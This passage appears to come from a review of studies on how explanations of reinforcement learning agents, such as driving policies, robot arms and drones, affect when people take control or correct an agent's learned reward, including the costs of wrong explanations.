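The researchers first tested how people respond to different faults, using the video game Pong, in which a player moves a paddle to hit a ball. The 72 participants saw six situations and mostly agreed that two were critical, because the ball had almost reached the paddle. One group then read only that the policy won 95% of its games. The other five groups saw sets of critical states that the researchers had assembled by hand. One set was correct, one left out an important state, two included states that were not critical, and one showed the agent making a wrong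 move. Participants then decided whether they would take control in each of the six situations.

Almost half of the participants who had seen the agent act correctly in similar states still took control needlessly in the critical situations. Those who had read only the 95% figure tended to take control even more often.

In one of the two critical situations, people who saw the wrong move took control more often than those who saw the correct set (p = 0.05). But they also took control more often when the paddle still had plenty of time (p < 0.01). Seeing a mistake therefore seems to have made people more cautious in general, leading to more needless interventions as well as more correct ones. When the set left out an important state or included unimportant ones, people took control slightly more often, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.11).

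The second study used real policies for a simulated car on a motorway. Policy A had trained for 10,000 rounds and crashed once every 700 time steps on average. Policy B had trained for 3,000 rounds and crashed once every 640, and it failed in some simple situations that A could handle. Sixty people saw both policies. One group saw ten critical states for each policy, another saw ten randomly chosen states, and the third watched a minute of ordinary driving. All participants then rated how likely they would be to take control in nine situations, seven of them critical.

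People who had seen the critical states were more willing to take control from B than from A (p = 0.001). The other two groups did not reliably distinguish between the policies. This is encouraging because the policies' crash rates were so similar.

The effect on misses is less clear. People who had seen the critical states were also less willing than the other groups to take control from either policy. For policy A, this probably meant fewer needless interventions. But policy B failed in at least two of the seven critical situations, so being less willing to take over from it could have meant more misses. Huang and colleagues analysed the seven situations together and did not report hits and misses separately. Participants also rated pictures with no time limit and never had to take control.

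### Choosing clips for takeover decisions

Menkes and colleagues looked for clips that would help people decide when to take over from an agent. They argue that the clips that best represent the agent's usual behaviour may not help with this decision. For example, a car may change lanes for no reason on an empty road, but the driver does not need to know this because it hardly affects safety or travel time.

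They proposed three ways to score a set of clips and tested one of them on people. To calculate this score, they train a simple program to predict the agent's actions using only the clips, then measure how well it predicts the agent's actions in other runs:

score = average of log P(action | state)

This approach treats the viewer as an imitator rather than as someone who infers a reward. A search program keeps the sets of clips that score well, mixes them and scores the new sets.

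The test used a simulated car with a deliberate fault. It drove well in three of four lanes, but in the leftmost lane it could only accelerate or, in another version, only brake. The 160 participants watched five runs, chosen for either a high or a low score. They then saw pairs of paused scenes and decided in which scene they would take control. Five of the ten pairs had a correct answer. People who watched the high-scoring runs chose correctly more often (p = 0.02) and were more likely to identify the left lane as the problem.

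This is fairly direct evidence that the choice of clips affects where people take over. But participants had to take over in exactly one scene from each pair, so they couldn't intervene too often or too rarely. The study measured whether people could tell which scene was worse, not whether they knew when to let the car drive. It also had no comparison group that saw no clips.

In an earlier pilot study, people who saw a collision in the clips tended to match them with other scenes of collisions, regardless of the cars' speeds and lane changes. A dramatic clip might therefore lead people to watch for crashes and overlook the conditions that cause them.

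### Correcting a robot's reward

People can also intervene by correcting what a robot has learned. Merker and colleagues tested a method called ambiguity-sensitive querying, in which a robot arm names the feature it is unsure of and asks for new demonstrations. In the study of 12 people described earlier, this method improved the learned reward by 0.021, while watching the robot or getting no guidance made the reward slightly worse.

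However, the robot also interpreted the demonstrations differently when it had named a feature. Ambiguity-sensitive querying extends the maximum-entropy model by giving every feature its own β:

P(τ) ∝ exp(β₁w₁φ₁(τ) + β₂w₂φ₂(τ) + …)

Here each β describes how carefully the demonstrator attended to one feature. If the β for "distance to the laptop" is close to 0, the demonstrations contain almost no information about how much the laptop matters. After the robot asks about the laptop, the algorithm gives this feature a low β in the original demonstrations and a high β in the new ones. For all the other features, it does the reverse.

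Merker and colleagues separated the two effects by reanalysing the same demonstrations without these weightings. The result with the explanation then fell from +0.021 to −0.017, about the same as in the other two conditions. When they applied the weighting in all three conditions, the explanation still did best, but the differences were no longer significant. The explanation alone therefore did not lead people to give demonstrations that an ordinary algorithm could learn more from. Its main benefit may have been that it let the algorithm safely assume what people were paying attention to.

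The explanation changed what people did. They nearly always reported concentrating on the named feature, and their demonstrations varied more on the other features. When they watched the robot instead of getting the explanation, they often misidentified the feature that needed work. But they did not find the task significantly less demanding with the explanation, and only five of the 12 preferred it. Another five preferred watching the robot, one of whom found it easier to make a small change to an existing movement.

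These results come from a setting that favored the explanations. The participants were experienced, the robot always named the right feature, and the researchers reminded people of all four objectives before each condition. A beginner who is told the wrong feature could concentrate on something the robot already does well, while the algorithm discounts what the demonstrations show about everything else.

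*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, October 2026), a follow-up from the same group, had people answer questions instead of moving the arm. A simulated robot showed them two possible movements and asked which was better. The study tested two changes. One was an *informed prior*, which keeps what the robot has learned about well-demonstrated features, starts again on the doubtful ones, and assumes that irrelevant ones have weights near zero. The other was an explanation that named the doubtful feature before the questions.

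Twelve people tried all four combinations and answered ten questions for each of two tasks. The informed prior and the explanation each improved the learned reward (both p < 0.001), and the explanation helped more when the robot also had the informed prior (p = 0.002). The explanation also reduced workload and made the questions easier to answer. As before, though, the algorithm interpreted answers differently when there was an explanation, because it assumed people considered only the named feature, so the result doesn't show how much the explanation would help by itself.

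In simulations where only one feature was doubtful, explanations helped most in the first few questions. Directing attention to that feature for longer made the learned reward worse, because the answers showed how to treat it but not how to balance it against the others. One participant was likewise unsure how much to prioritise the named feature.

Participants in the follow-up also always received the right feature name. In the simulations, when the robot wrongly treated a well-demonstrated feature as doubtful, it discarded what it had learned about that feature and did worse until it had asked enough questions to recover.

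### Approving or rejecting a learned reward

People could also catch a wrong reward before anyone uses the agent. In *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023) describe a self-driving car that learns from examples in which drivers stop for people walking dogs. The examples fit a reward for stopping for pedestrians, for pedestrians with dogs, for pedestrians or dogs, or for any object, including a plastic bag. A car that learned to stop only for pedestrians with dogs might not stop for a dog on its own.

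The method explains the car's reward in a situation from the examples, such as a person crossing with a dog, by showing the reward and how much each feature contributed to it. If the dog contributed almost nothing, a human tester can see that the car might ignore a stray dog, even though no example included one. The tester then rejects the explanation and chooses a better one from another candidate reward. The algorithm updates the candidates' probabilities and repeats the process until the tester approves every explanation.

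Mahmud and colleagues proved that each choice between two explanations halves the set of possible rewards on average, so seven choices would remove about 99% of it. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum, that the explanations vary randomly and that the tester is always right. They also proved that a single explanation written by the tester could identify the reward, but it would have to list every weight, so the tester would already need to know the whole reward function.

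They tested the method in five simulated environments and reported no human participants. It usually produced better rewards than standard IRL, but the results depended on the form of the explanation. In the dog-walking test, the best possible policy lost 2 points on average, and standard IRL, which uses no explanations, lost about 4.2. The method lost about 2 with explanations that included whether each feature raised or lowered the reward, but 15.6 with saliency maps. The maps showed that dogs mattered but not whether the car should avoid them or drive towards them. A tester could therefore approve a map for a car with exactly the wrong goal, and the approval would count as evidence for that goal.

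### Correcting the person's idea of the reward

Sometimes the robot has to correct the person. Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes (2019), in *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning*, built a robot that tries to work out which part of the reward function its human partner is missing. It compares the person's actions with those of simulated players who each know only some of the reward function, and picks the closest match. It then adds one missing part at a time to that player's reward function, simulates the rest of the task, and tells the person about the part that would help most.

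Twenty-six university students each worked with the robot on a puzzle similar to Sudoku, filling a 6-by-6 grid with coloured blocks. No row could contain the same colour twice, and no block could touch another of the same colour. If a student picked a block that would make the puzzle impossible to finish, the robot interrupted to warn that the move would lead to failure. In some cases it also explained which rule the move would eventually break.

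Eight of 10 games ended in failure when the robot gave only a warning, compared with 2 of 10 when it gave a reason. Tabrez and colleagues had not planned this comparison and did not report a statistical test, but Fisher's exact test on these numbers gives a p-value of about 0.02. Several students who received only a warning wrote that they ignored it because the robot gave no reason. In the two games that failed even though the robot gave a reason, one student was too absorbed to listen and the other had come to see the robot as a competitor.

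However, the students may have understood the full reward, since they had learned both rules and practised them on test puzzles before the game started. Their mistakes could easily have come from not planning far enough ahead, and the robot's explanation pointed out the consequence of those mistakes. The method assumes that people plan well but misunderstand the reward, so it could misdiagnose a mistake even when its advice helps.

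The robot also had every solution to the puzzle, so the students were always right to follow its advice. The study shows that giving people a reason can make them more willing to follow good advice. A convincing reason might also make them follow bad advice, but the study did not test this.

### Changing the agent's surroundings

Most people who use an agent can't retrain it, but they can often change its surroundings, for example by moving a box out of its way. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim et al., 2025) aims to show people what would have to be different for an agent to do what they wanted. Some agents train with the help of a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. Singh and colleagues trained a second network on the same data in reverse order. Given the action the user would have preferred and its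 result, this network generates an image of the situation that should have come before that action.

Seventy people watched videos of an agent in a modified version of Crafter, where it had to make coffee from odd ingredients such as lava. In each video, the researchers had changed something in the agent's surroundings, and the agent failed or worked inefficiently. Everyone saw four still images from the video, and 37 people also saw what the agent had expected at those moments. All the participants then tried to identify the cause by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess would be right about 6% of the time.

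| Change to the surroundings | Correct with explanation | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed a non-essential object | 27% | 3% |
| Moved an essential object | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked an essential object | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an essential object | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

The differences were significant in all four cases, and people with the explanation did not take longer. This is one of the larger effects of an explanation on non-experts. But the participants could look for the difference between two pictures, which is much easier than working out an agent's trade-offs. The researchers had also trained the agents to be unusually inflexible, so that a small change would make them fail.

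Participants only had to name the cause. Singh and colleagues expect that people could use that knowledge to control an agent, but they did not test whether anyone could choose a change that worked. Putting back a missing pan is an obvious fix, but other cases are harder. To speed up the delivery robot, an operator might lay a board over the mud, but would first need to know that the robot's sensors would not register the board as mud.

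People who saw the explanations also trusted the agent more (p = 0.034), although it had performed badly in every video. If that trust carried over to situations where they should intervene, they could fail to do so.

### When the explanation is wrong

An operator who relies on a wrongly inferred reward could fail to intervene when needed or intervene needlessly. Suppose the operator has to stop a delivery robot before it carries a delicate parcel into mud. The robot's true penalty for each muddy cell equals 3 extra steps, so it goes around two muddy cells only if the detour adds fewer than 6 steps. If the explanation gives the penalty as 10, the operator will expect the robot to take a detour that adds 12 steps, and won't stop it before it drives into the mud. If the explanation gives the penalty as 1, the operator will expect the robot to drive through the mud even when the detour adds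 only 4 steps, and will stop it unnecessarily.

None of the studies in this section gave people a wrong inferred reward and then measured when they took over. Two studies of other kinds of explanation suggest that wrong ones could cause both errors.

In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) showed 232 people videos of a simulated self-driving car. They analysed 24 driving situations, each in three versions. The car drove the same way in all three, always safely and lawfully. The car's explanation was correct in one version, gave the right action but the wrong reason in another, and got both wrong in the third.

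Wrong explanations made people less comfortable relying on the car and more inclined to take control, and the effect was stronger when both parts of the explanation were wrong. People also rated the car's driving ability lower, although the driving was identical. The car never made a driving mistake, so taking control would always have been unnecessary. But participants only gave ratings and could not take over. They also saw all three versions of each situation, which probably made the errors more obvious than they would be on a real journey. Their distrust was also somewhat reasonable, since a car that gives the wrong reason for stopping might have misread the road.

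In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) found signs of the opposite problem. Participants watched recordings of simulated search missions by several drones, with explanations of the drones' actions shown on a map. The drones did not use reinforcement learning. In one recording, a drone mistook an object for a person and started following it. In another, a drone correctly detected mist and flew lower and more slowly.

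Online participants with no drone experience answered 62.5% of questions about the mission correctly when the drone was right, but only 23% when it was wrong. Five of seven experts also believed that the drone had found a person. A supervisor who accepts a false detection has no reason to call the drone back, which could lead to a miss.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made people more likely to accept the drones' mistakes. But every participant saw explanations, so the study can't show whether people would have done better without them. The recordings also differed in other ways. Most participants checked the drone's video or wanted to, and several complained that they couldn't make out the objects in it. Participants may have accepted the explanation because they had nothing better to rely on.

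That difficulty could also help explain why the two studies support different conclusions. Anyone who can drive can see that a car has stopped for a cyclist and not for a red light, but a blurred shape on the ground is hard to identify. An operator can't see a mud penalty and has to infer it from the robot's detours. A wrong penalty might therefore go unnoticed for a long time, especially since people are often confident about an agent's goal when they are wrong.

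More detail did not help the drone supervisors. In recordings where two drones gave explanations at once, 64% of the online participants understood both events with short explanations and 48% with detailed ones, though each group was small. A direct request for help worked better, as six of the seven experts noticed when a drone reported a failure and requested manual control, and said they would have taken over.

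Whether explanations are worth having overall depends on how often they are wrong. In the invented case of 100 episodes, correct explanations reduced the total cost from 96 to 60. Suppose that people with a wrong explanation stop the agent in only 4 of the 20 episodes that need it and in 16 of the other 80. The cost is then 16 × 10 + 16 = 176. If a share q of explanations is wrong, explanations reduce the average cost as long as

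60(1 − q) + 176q < 96

or q is below about 31%. The limit would be higher if people could spot some of the wrong explanations, for example by comparing the penalty they have read with the detours they see.
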